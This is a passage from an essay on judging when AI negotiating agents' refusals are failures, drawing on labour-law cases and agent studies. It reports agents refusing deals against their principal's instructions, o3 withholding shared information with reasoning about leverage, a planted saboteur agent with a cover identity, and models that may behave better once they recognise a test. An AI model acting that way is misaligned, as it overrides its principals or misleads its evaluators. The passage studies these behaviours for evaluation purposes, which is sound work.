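### Is a refusal test a benchmark or a litmus test?

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of scoring AI agents on economic tasks. A benchmark measures ability, so a higher score means a better agent. A litmus test measures how an agent resolves a tradeoff that has no objectively correct answer, so its score describes a tendency and doesn't rank the agents.

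In one of their benchmarks, an agent with a fixed budget has to find the best combination of equipment to buy. A hidden formula determines how good each purchase is, so a best answer exists. In one of their litmus tests, an agent assigns workers to tasks for a company. It has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay for the workers, with no guidance on how much each matters. A score of 1 means the agent put revenue first, and 0 means it put equality first. GPT-4o scored 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.16, so both leaned heavily towards equality, GPT-4o more so. Neither score is better than the other. (Both models date from 2024.)

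Fish and colleagues also check whether an agent is competent enough for its score to be meaningful. They ask it to pursue revenue alone, then equality alone, and measure how well it does. Both models scored above 0.9 out of 1, so they didn't favour equality just because they were unable to raise revenue. Similarly, a model that refuses 10 after its principal has asked only for money may have misunderstood the game. If so, its refusals elsewhere would be poor evidence that it values fairness.

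They treat competition between two sellers who repeatedly set their own prices as a key test. A benchmark that rewarded the sellers' joint profits would give the highest scores to sellers that collude against their customers. If it instead rewarded each seller for the best response to its rival's current price, it would penalize a strategy that gives up profit now to earn more later.

A label based on total surplus penalizes every refusal meant to deter lopsided offers, and one based on the payoff from a single offer is valid only if later interactions don't matter.

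Whether a test can count refusals as failures depends on how much the scenario specifies. If the principal wants as much money as possible from one private, final offer, and no one could have predicted the response, refusing an offer of 10 is wrong and the test is a benchmark. If the prompt asks the agent to negotiate well and be fair, both accepting and refusing are defensible. In that case, the evaluator can report how often each model refuses, but calling those refusals failures adds a value judgment that the scenario doesn't support.

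Even a precise scenario doesn't always settle whether a refusal is a failure. If the proposer can read the agent's code before making an offer, theories of rational choice give different answers on whether the agent should accept 10. The equilibrium Liang and Xu used as a benchmark gives a right answer for two rational players, but an agent facing a less rational partner may do better by departing from it.

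### How US labour law combines both kinds of rule

For decades, US law has had to define when a refusal in wage negotiations is a breach of duty. It prohibits a few kinds of conduct outright, and everything else is judged in context.

Section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith. Childs (2025) explained for a federal appeals court in *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board* that this duty doesn't require either side to reach an agreement or make a particular concession. Turning down a profitable offer therefore isn't unlawful in itself. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, tells employers in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* that they may "bargain hard" as long as they seek an agreement in good faith.

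Some conduct is unlawful whatever its motive. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), an employer had changed sick leave and raised wages while it was still negotiating. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that such changes are unlawful even without a finding of overall bad faith, because they bypass the negotiation as effectively as a flat refusal to talk. Employers also may not withhold relevant information or refuse to sign a contract they have already agreed to. The signing rule applies to unions too, according to the NLRB's *Collective bargaining*.

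Even these prohibitions have exceptions. An employer may change conditions during the talks if the union is keeping them from reaching either an agreement or an impasse, or if an economic emergency requires prompt action.

Otherwise, the NLRB considers the whole course of dealing, including the parties' earlier relations and how the talks went. It tries to distinguish hard bargaining from "surface bargaining", in which one side pretends to negotiate but means to prevent a deal.

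A finding of bad faith doesn't entitle the other side to the terms it asked for. In *H. K. Porter v. NLRB*, the Board found that a company had refused to deduct union dues from wages solely to block a contract, and ordered it to agree to the deductions. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board can make the parties negotiate but can't impose terms. By analogy, an evaluator can criticise how an agent negotiated without saying that it should have accepted 10.

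Labour law is only a partial analogy. Employers and unions usually have to keep dealing with each other, and Congress imposed the duty to bargain in good faith partly because their bargaining power is unequal. Most commercial negotiators, by contrast, may walk away for any reason. Labour law shows how to combine fixed and context-dependent rules, but it doesn't establish that an AI agent owes good faith to everyone who proposes a deal.

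### The General Electric case

After a damaging strike in 1946, General Electric adopted a new approach to bargaining, which critics named Boulwarism after Lemuel Boulware, one of the company's vice presidents. The company asked its local managers what workers wanted, worked out what it could afford, and made one "fair, firm offer", which it promoted heavily to employees and the public. It would correct mistakes in the offer but wouldn't improve it just because the union objected or went on strike.

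Kaufman (1969), in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, described how this worked in 1960. The company called the union's demands "astronomical" but wouldn't say what they would cost. When the union asked how many employees would have benefited from one of the company's proposals, a negotiator answered, "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent." Days before the contract expired, the union suggested reallocating money within the company's total. The company's chief negotiator replied that the company would "look ridiculous" if it changed its offer so late. The union struck, gave up after about three weeks, and signed.

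General Electric's talks with the union ended in a deal, so if only impasses counted as failures, neither side would have failed. Yet the NLRB found that General Electric had bargained in bad faith, and the court agreed by two votes to one. Kaufman wrote that an employer may open with its best offer and needn't make concessions. But it may not combine a take-it-or-leave-it approach with publicity so unbending that the employer can no longer change its position.

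Nobody in the case challenged the fairness of the offer. The court objected because the company had deliberately given up its flexibility, which resembles the commitments that can leave two AI agents with incompatible demands. By the court's reasoning, a proposer could bargain in bad faith while offering 50 or in good faith while offering 10.

*Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining* noted that the company's method seemed able to reach the same results as ordinary haggling more efficiently. In the 90–10 example, a sincere final offer also saves time, and the responder can't tell how sincere it is.

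### Critics of judging the whole course of dealing

Judge Friendly, dissenting in the General Electric case, complained that the company couldn't know what it was allowed to do. The Board had condemned the combination of a firm offer taken to "an unknown point X", publicity taken to an equally unknown point Y, and several other items. The two majority judges also explained the offence differently. Judge Kaufman objected to the combination of bargaining methods and publicity, while Judge Waterman objected only to the company's advertising firmness as a policy in itself. Friendly added that a union is just as bound to its position when it wins a good contract from one employer and announces that it will take no less from others.

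In *Good Faith in Labor Negotiations*, Gross, Cullen and Hanslowe (1968) argued for abandoning the approach, which they considered too easy to abuse when judging past conduct and of little use as a guide to future conduct. In a 1930s case, the NLRB treated the Reed & Prince company's hostile publicity as evidence of a bad motive. The publicity was legal, so the Board couldn't order the company to stop it and could only tell it to bargain in good faith. Gross and colleagues preferred a short list of specific duties, such as giving relevant information, sending negotiators with some authority, and making reasonable counterproposals.

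A more recent case shows how differently the same conduct can be judged. George Washington University Hospital and its workers' union held 30 bargaining sessions between 2016 and 2018. The hospital insisted on sweeping control over working conditions and an end to binding arbitration, and for most of the talks it also demanded a ban on strikes. In 2021 a divided NLRB called this lawful hard bargaining. The Board later set that decision aside because one member had owned shares in a fund that included the hospital's parent company. In 2024 a different panel reviewed the same record and found that the hospital had bargained in bad faith.

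Childs upheld the second decision in June 2025. In August, the hospital asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NLRB v. District Hospital Partners, L.P., et al* (2025).

The Board's 2024 reasoning relied partly on comparing the hospital's offer with no contract, a test AI evaluators can use too. It found that the hospital's main proposals, taken together, would have left the workers worse off than no contract. Someone who sincerely wants a deal has little reason to keep making offers that the other side would be foolish to accept. By that measure, the 90–10 offer isn't suspicious, because it leaves the agent's side 10 better off than no deal would.

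Unpredictability should be a smaller problem for AI evaluators than for the NLRB, which has to reconstruct one history from disputed evidence. Evaluators write the facts themselves and can rerun the scenario. But a developer wouldn't know what to fix from an overall verdict of "uncooperative", and two evaluators could reach that verdict for different reasons. A list of specific failures avoids both problems, as long as their exceptions are rare or easy to rule out.

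### Where a fixed label survives

**Refusing every possible deal** is a strong candidate for a fixed failure label. If a contract creates 100 and an agent refuses every offer from 1 to 99, it isn't holding out for better terms, because no terms would satisfy it. One refusal of 10 doesn't show this, so the evaluator has to test several offers. Refusing everything can still be right if the contract is illegal, if each side has a good enough alternative, or if the principal has forbidden any deal with this proposer. A very generous offer might also be a fraud. The fixed label holds if the evaluator designs the scenario to rule out all of these, which is possible.

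**Refusing against clear instructions** is also a failure in most cases. If the principal has said to accept any final offer above 0, an agent that refuses 10 because the split is unfair puts its own standard ahead of its principal's. Turning down an early offer may be acceptable if the 10 remains available, so the label should cover only final offers. Refusing may also be right if the agent discovers a hidden cost or a serious harm to a third party and has no time to ask its principal, so the label fits only scenarios without such surprises.

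**Backing out of agreed terms** is the closest match to the fixed prohibitions in labour law. Suppose the agent asks for 40, the proposer agrees, and the agent then refuses to sign, hoping to get 50. The agent can't claim that 40 was unfair, since it named the figure. It has an excuse if the proposer lied about the contract or changed the wording, or if the agent had made clear that its principal still had to approve. An evaluator can check the transcript for each of these excuses.

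A fixed label for **refusing any offer that would leave the principal better off** would cover refusing the 90–10 offer, but exceptions are too common for the label to work. Principals often set a minimum, proposers often make a better offer after a refusal, and some proposers will deal with the agent again. A scenario can rule out all three, as a one-off ultimatum game does. Otherwise, the evaluator has to check whether any of them applies before calling the refusal a failure.

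## What would criteria that depend on context look like?

An evaluator who judges refusals by their circumstances has to decide which facts to check, in what order, and what verdict follows from each. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) was based on the same general idea, that how a model should behave depends on the interaction.

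The seven questions below turn this idea into a procedure. They combine conditions from game theory, legal ethics and labour law, and nobody has validated them as a set. They apply only to the agent's decision. An agent can be blameless even if the negotiation as a whole failed, or the proposer or the principal made a mistake.

### Seven questions in order

1. **Did the offer beat the outside option?** If it didn't, the refusal was justified, and the evaluator can skip to question 7.
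2. **What had the principal authorised?** A floor above the offer justifies refusing. If the principal wanted the agent to take any final offer above 0, refusing one is a failure. Either way, the evaluator can skip to question 7. It is also a failure if the agent didn't know what its principal wanted, could easily have asked in time, and didn't.
3. **What could the agent know?** The evaluator answers the remaining questions using only what the agent knew or could easily have found out.
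4. **Could the refusal influence later offers?** These may come from the same proposer, from others who hear of the refusal, or from proposers who can predict it.
5. **Did the agent make a counteroffer or stay open to revision?** If the talks could continue, an agent that names terms it would sign gives the proposer a way to save the deal.
6. **Was the value destroyed proportionate to what it protected?** The expected gain has to exceed the loss, and the agent shouldn't have had a cheaper way to get it.
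7. **Who else was harmed?** The answer can change the verdict in either direction, because an impasse can hurt third parties and so can a deal.

To answer question 5, the evaluator has to look beyond the final vote. In all 60 games of Ali's last experiment, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan had asked for one that helped all three groups. But a counteroffer doesn't prove much on its own, since an agent that answers the 90–10 offer by demanding 99 has also made one.

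An agent that thinks 50 is fair and always refuses a final offer of 49 does badly on question 6, because it could defend the same principle with proportionate rejection and nearly always save the contract.

The verdict is "failure" if the agent clearly had a better choice and "justified" if refusing was a reasonable choice on the facts it had. It is "undetermined" if a missing fact could change the answer, or if reasonable standards give different answers on facts that everyone knows. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes plans for similarly cautious tests of whether models will use arrangements that make conflict less costly. The tests look for unambiguous mistakes, such as rejecting an arrangement out of confusion about the other side's incentives, and don't count rejections made for legitimate reasons.

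### Six versions of the 90–10 offer

In each version below, the agent refuses the 10. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the outside option is 0, the principal wants as much money as possible on average, and the offer is final. Nobody could have predicted the refusal or will hear of it, and the agent knows all this.

| What is different | What refusing does for the principal | Deciding question | Verdict |
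|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Loses 10 and gains nothing | 4 | Failure |
| Another buyer has promised 25 | Gets 25 instead of 10 | 1 | Justified |
| The principal has set a floor of 30 | Keeps to the principal's terms | 2 | Justified |
| The proposer will make three more offers on average, and a refusal has an even chance of raising them all from 10 to 40 | Loses 10 and gains 45 on average | 4 and 6 | Justified |
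| Refusing brings an offer of 40 one time in ten and otherwise ends the talks | Swaps a certain 10 for an average of 4 | 6 | Failure |
| Proposers read the agent's code and offer 40 if it would refuse 10, but this one misread it | Loses 10 under a policy that usually earns 40 | 4 | Undetermined |

Under a fixed label, all six refusals are failures. Under criteria that depend on context, the last one is undetermined even when the evaluator knows every relevant fact, because causal and logical decision theory can differ on whether to refuse an offer that has already arrived. An evaluator could settle the case by announcing in advance which theory the test assumes, but a developer who prefers the other theory could fairly object.

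None of these versions involves a third party. Suppose the returning proposer's contract supplies the clinic from the earlier example, where an impasse harms the patients by the equivalent of 50. Refusing then makes the principal and the patients lose a combined 60 and gains 45, so an agent that knew about the patients has failed. If the refusal were certain to raise the later offers, it would gain 90 on average, but none of that would go to the patients. The evaluator would then have to state how much weight the patients deserve before judging whether the agent failed.

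The same questions work for grading acceptances. An agent that accepts all six offers has a perfect record under the fixed label, but it costs its principal 15 when another buyer has promised 25, goes below the floor of 30, and gives up an average net gain of 35 when the proposer will return.

### Matched scenarios

An agent that refuses everything will get some of these cases right by luck. An evaluator can find out what an agent's refusals depend on by using matched scenarios, which are identical except for one fact. Each kind of refusal should depend on a different fact.

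- **Deterrent refusals** should become rarer when the encounter is private and final. Some may remain if the proposer could have predicted them, so the evaluator should vary that separately.
- **Refusals for a principal** should follow the principal's floor. The agent should accept 10 if the floor is 5 and refuse it if the floor is 30.
- **Hard bargaining** should follow the odds of a better offer. If refusing could bring 40 or end the talks, refusals should be common when the chance of 40 is 60% and rare when it is 10%.

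If an agent's refusals don't change with any of these facts, it may have a fixed idea of fairness, misunderstand the game, or be repeating a pattern from its training. The evaluator should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the proposer's name. If that changes the refusal rate as much as a relevant fact does, the agent is probably reacting to wording.

Matched scenarios also limit how many refusals a developer can excuse as attempts to deter low offers. Suppose a model refuses 62% of 90–10 offers when the proposer will return and 60% when the encounter is private, final and unpredictable. Deterrence then accounts for only about two percentage points of the 62% refusal rate.

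The evaluator needs enough runs to measure such differences. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a system that explains a model's behaviour by editing the prompt and measuring the effect of each edit over 30 responses. With 30 runs of each version and a refusal rate near one half, a difference of up to about 25 percentage points could be due to chance. With 200 runs of each, the margin is still about 10 points, too wide to detect a two-point difference.

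It is easy to change two facts by accident, as Ali did in the first experiment with this design. One version of the proposer saw how many groups each plan would help, but it also saw an extra reminder that a plan needed three votes. Agreements rose from 1 to 37 out of 60, and either change could have been responsible. In a new set of 60 games, Ali gave both versions the reminder and varied only whether the proposer saw the counts. Agreements rose from 6 to 31 with the counts shown.

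The voters never saw the counts and followed the same rule throughout, yet impasses fell from 54 to 29 because the proposer had more information. Someone who counted only the no votes would think the voters had become much more cooperative. Ali also points out that a proposer could do well by picking any plan marked with a three, without thinking about how the others would vote. Similarly, an agent that accepts whenever it reads "private and final" may be responding to the phrase rather than to what it means, so the evaluator should word each fact in several ways.

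An evaluator can also vary what the agent knows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced TERMS-Bench in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. They had each of 13 agents negotiate prices in the same 1,800 episodes with a program whose hidden limits and rules the researchers had set. To find out why agents fell short of the best possible strategy, the researchers gave them more information in repeated episodes. In one version the agent received the exact probabilities for the program's hidden traits, and in another it received the traits themselves.

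For example, suppose half of all proposers who make the 90–10 offer will raise it to 40 after a refusal and the other half will walk away.

1. An agent that wrongly thinks a raise is unlikely accepts the 10.
2. An agent that knows the odds are even refuses, and averages 20.
3. An agent that knows which kind of proposer it faces refuses the flexible ones and accepts 10 from the rest, which averages 25.

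The first agent earns 15 less than it could have with full information. It lost 10 by misjudging the odds, which may be its own fault, and 5 because it couldn't know which proposer it faced. If an agent with full information still refuses 10 from a proposer who will walk away, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusal. These comparisons assume that the proposer behaves as simulated, but a real one may not follow the evaluator's rules.

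### Telling unwilling agents from incapable ones

An agent may refuse a good deal because it is unwilling to take it or because it can't work out that the deal is good. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) developed a way to separate unwillingness from incompetence in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* They put ten copies of a model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each copy had tasks that required four pieces of information, and other copies held most of the pieces. Copies could ask for what they needed and send what they had. The sender lost nothing, since it kept the information it sent, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the company's total revenue.

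The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the models mainly had to decide whether to share. When software answered all the requests, the models only had to ask for the right information and submit their finished tasks. The table shows how many tasks each group completed, as a percentage of what a simple, fully cooperative program achieved.

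| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Answers automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did similarly badly when nothing was automated, but apparently for opposite reasons. GPT-5 mini could do the work when it didn't have to rely on other copies of itself to share information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for information and finishing tasks.

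The separation isn't perfect, because models still had to submit their own tasks when software made the requests. In that condition, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the information, so some of its low willingness score comes from tasks it didn't submit. GPT-5 mini completed only about half as many tasks with automated requests as without them. Unwillingness alone doesn't easily explain this drop, because the model could withhold information in both conditions.

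Yadav, Black and Sourbut also tried two remedies. Paying the sender a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if o3 had been unwilling to share. Step-by-step instructions helped GPT-5 mini more than the bonus did, although the automated test had suggested that it was also unwilling to share.

To look for motives, they searched the models' private reasoning for phrases about withholding information or gaining leverage. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's entries and none of Claude Sonnet 4's. This fits the other results but doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

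A refusal test could use the same method. In one version, software would calculate the payoffs and the odds, leaving the agent only to decide. If the agent then stops refusing offers of 10, it had probably been miscalculating. In another version, the agent would name the lowest amount it would accept, and software would accept or refuse offers on that basis. An agent that names 5 but refuses 10 when it negotiates for itself isn't following its own policy.

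The results don't carry over as easily as the method. Nobody in the simulated company had anything to gain by withholding information, and their instructions were to cooperate. An agent that refuses the 90–10 offer may have good reasons that this experiment was designed to exclude.

### A blocker among hard bargainers

Some agents refuse in order to make the talks fail. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, planted such an agent in a group of five that negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a package needed four of the five votes to pass. No package could satisfy the planted agent, because its minimum score was higher than any package could reach. It had a cover identity with plausible preferences, and it was told that going along with the majority when its vote didn't matter would make it look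 like "a cooperative party with a high bar".

In the main setting, two of the honest parties were hard bargainers. When the agents had no trust scores, these two rejected 72% of the packages that beat their own minimum with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 81% with Grok 4.1 Fast. A high rejection rate is therefore a poor way to tell a saboteur from an honest party that wants better terms.

Other evidence worked better. After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted one another by entering reports of good and bad behaviour into a formula, following a rubric, or choosing their own criteria. The rubric covered whether a party blocked packages when its vote was decisive, rejected packages that most others accepted, made proposals that nobody wanted, or voted against its stated priorities. By the fifth game, honest parties gave the blocker their lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments,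 whichever method they used.

No method was best for both models. Over all 20 games, the rubric identified the blocker in about 75% of Gemini's assessments and 96% of Grok's. With their own criteria, Gemini identified it in about 98% and Grok in 75% to 89%. Every game had exactly one blocker, so these figures measure how well agents could rank their counterparts. An evaluator should worry most about an agent accusing an honest hard bargainer in a group with no blocker, and the figures don't measure how often that would happen.

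Trust scores also varied with the assessor's own role. When Grok agents chose their own criteria and had guidance on using trust, hard bargainers gave the blocker an average trust score of 0.56 out of 1, while more flexible agents gave it 0.31. Sarker and colleagues suggest that hard bargainers read steady rejection as reliability, while the others read it as unwillingness to cooperate. With the rubric, the gap between roles was at most 0.02 for the models that reasoned before answering. Each party always had the same role, so the parties' identities might explain part of the difference, but the results are still a good reason to give judges written criteria.

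Even an evaluator who knows which party is the blocker can blame the wrong party for an impasse. Every game had at least eight packages that would have satisfied all four honest parties, who could have passed one without the blocker's vote. In around 90% of the failed games between Gemini agents with trust scores, such a package came to a vote and failed because one hard bargainer rejected it along with the blocker. These hard bargainers usually distrusted the blocker, but they almost never recognised that its no vote made theirs decisive.

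Those votes aren't automatically failures under the seven questions, because the hard bargainers were instructed to turn down packages that barely beat their minimum unless they had strong evidence that the others would offer no more. Many of their refusals early in a game are excusable for that reason. When the blocker is known and few rounds are left, a hard bargainer has much less reason to expect a better package.

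Evaluators could also use a planted blocker to test their judges. They would give the judges transcripts of blockers and honest hard bargainers, including some from groups where everyone is honest, and count how often the judges mistake one for the other.

### Can evaluators make this work?

Developers might use context to excuse any refusal. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the rules and fixing the facts before the test, so that a developer can't claim afterwards that the proposer might have come back. Ali fixed the cases and the main comparison before running each set of 60 games.

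This doesn't work for transcripts of real negotiations, where nobody fixed the facts in advance. Evaluators can also bias a test by choosing which facts to include. They can avoid hard cases by calling them undetermined, so they should report how many cases they gave that label. If a model's 100 refusals include 20 failures, 40 justified refusals and 40 undetermined ones, the true share of refusals that are failures could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

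Another objection is that **judges can't answer seven questions reliably**. If a judge answered each one correctly 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all seven answers would be right only about 70% of the time. But in a prepared scenario, a program can answer most of the questions from the facts the evaluator wrote. If that left the judge only two questions, the judge would get both right about 90% of the time.

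The wording of the questions matters at least as much as their number. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models checked reports against a list and passed only those that met every item. With a handwritten list of six items, the models passed about 96% of the correct reports. With the first four items of a generated list, they passed only 21%. When asked instead for a single overall verdict, one model passed every report that had missed a finding, because it had not been told to check for completeness.

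*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges came closest to human raters when a criterion pointed to something visible in the text. A judge can see a counteroffer in a transcript but often can't see whether a refusal was proportionate. Evaluators can make some criteria more concrete, as *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, did with its rule that an ordinary refusal doesn't count as threatening language unless the agent also threatens a consequence.

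In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a model judge scored agents' behaviour using a fixed rubric that allowed only observable evidence, not guesses about hidden intentions. The model gave exactly the same score as the humans on 91.8% of 1,080 items. The most common reason for disagreement was that the model gave full credit for something the humans thought the agent had only partly done.

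Evaluators should report how often judges agree, but agreement among model judges isn't enough. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with one another but not with humans. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends comparing the judge's verdicts on each item with trusted labels and reporting how often it wrongly gives a pass or a fail. Evaluators should also ask about each item separately, because a judge's answer to one can change depending on the others on the list, a problem that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses. None of these steps helps when human experts disagree about what is proportionate. In those cases, the right verdict is "undetermined".

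**Models may recognise the test** and behave better than they would in a real negotiation. Evaluators can publish the rules but keep the scenarios secret, and they can score a model's policy across many ordinary-looking cases so that the model can't do well by spotting a few. Matched scenarios don't solve this, because a model that recognises both versions as tests can respond correctly to the changed fact there and still ignore it elsewhere. Publishing the rules may even help developers train a model to do this. Records of real negotiations would be a useful check, but they rarely include both sides' outside options.

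**Testing more facts also takes many more negotiations.** Running each of the six versions 200 times already takes 1,200. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists bargaining games with three stakes, two limits on the number of rounds, four levels of impatience for each player, and separate settings for whether players can send messages and whether they know each other's impatience. Testing every combination would take 384 versions, while changing one fact at a time from a single starting point would take only 12.

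Scoring policies across many cases also leaves people with less to judge, because a program can count refusals in each version and people need to check only a sample. But changing one fact at a time can miss facts that matter only in combination. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the larger Llama demanded a greater share of larger sums only when it played for itself against another AI. An evaluator who started with a human proposer and changed one fact at a time could have missed this.
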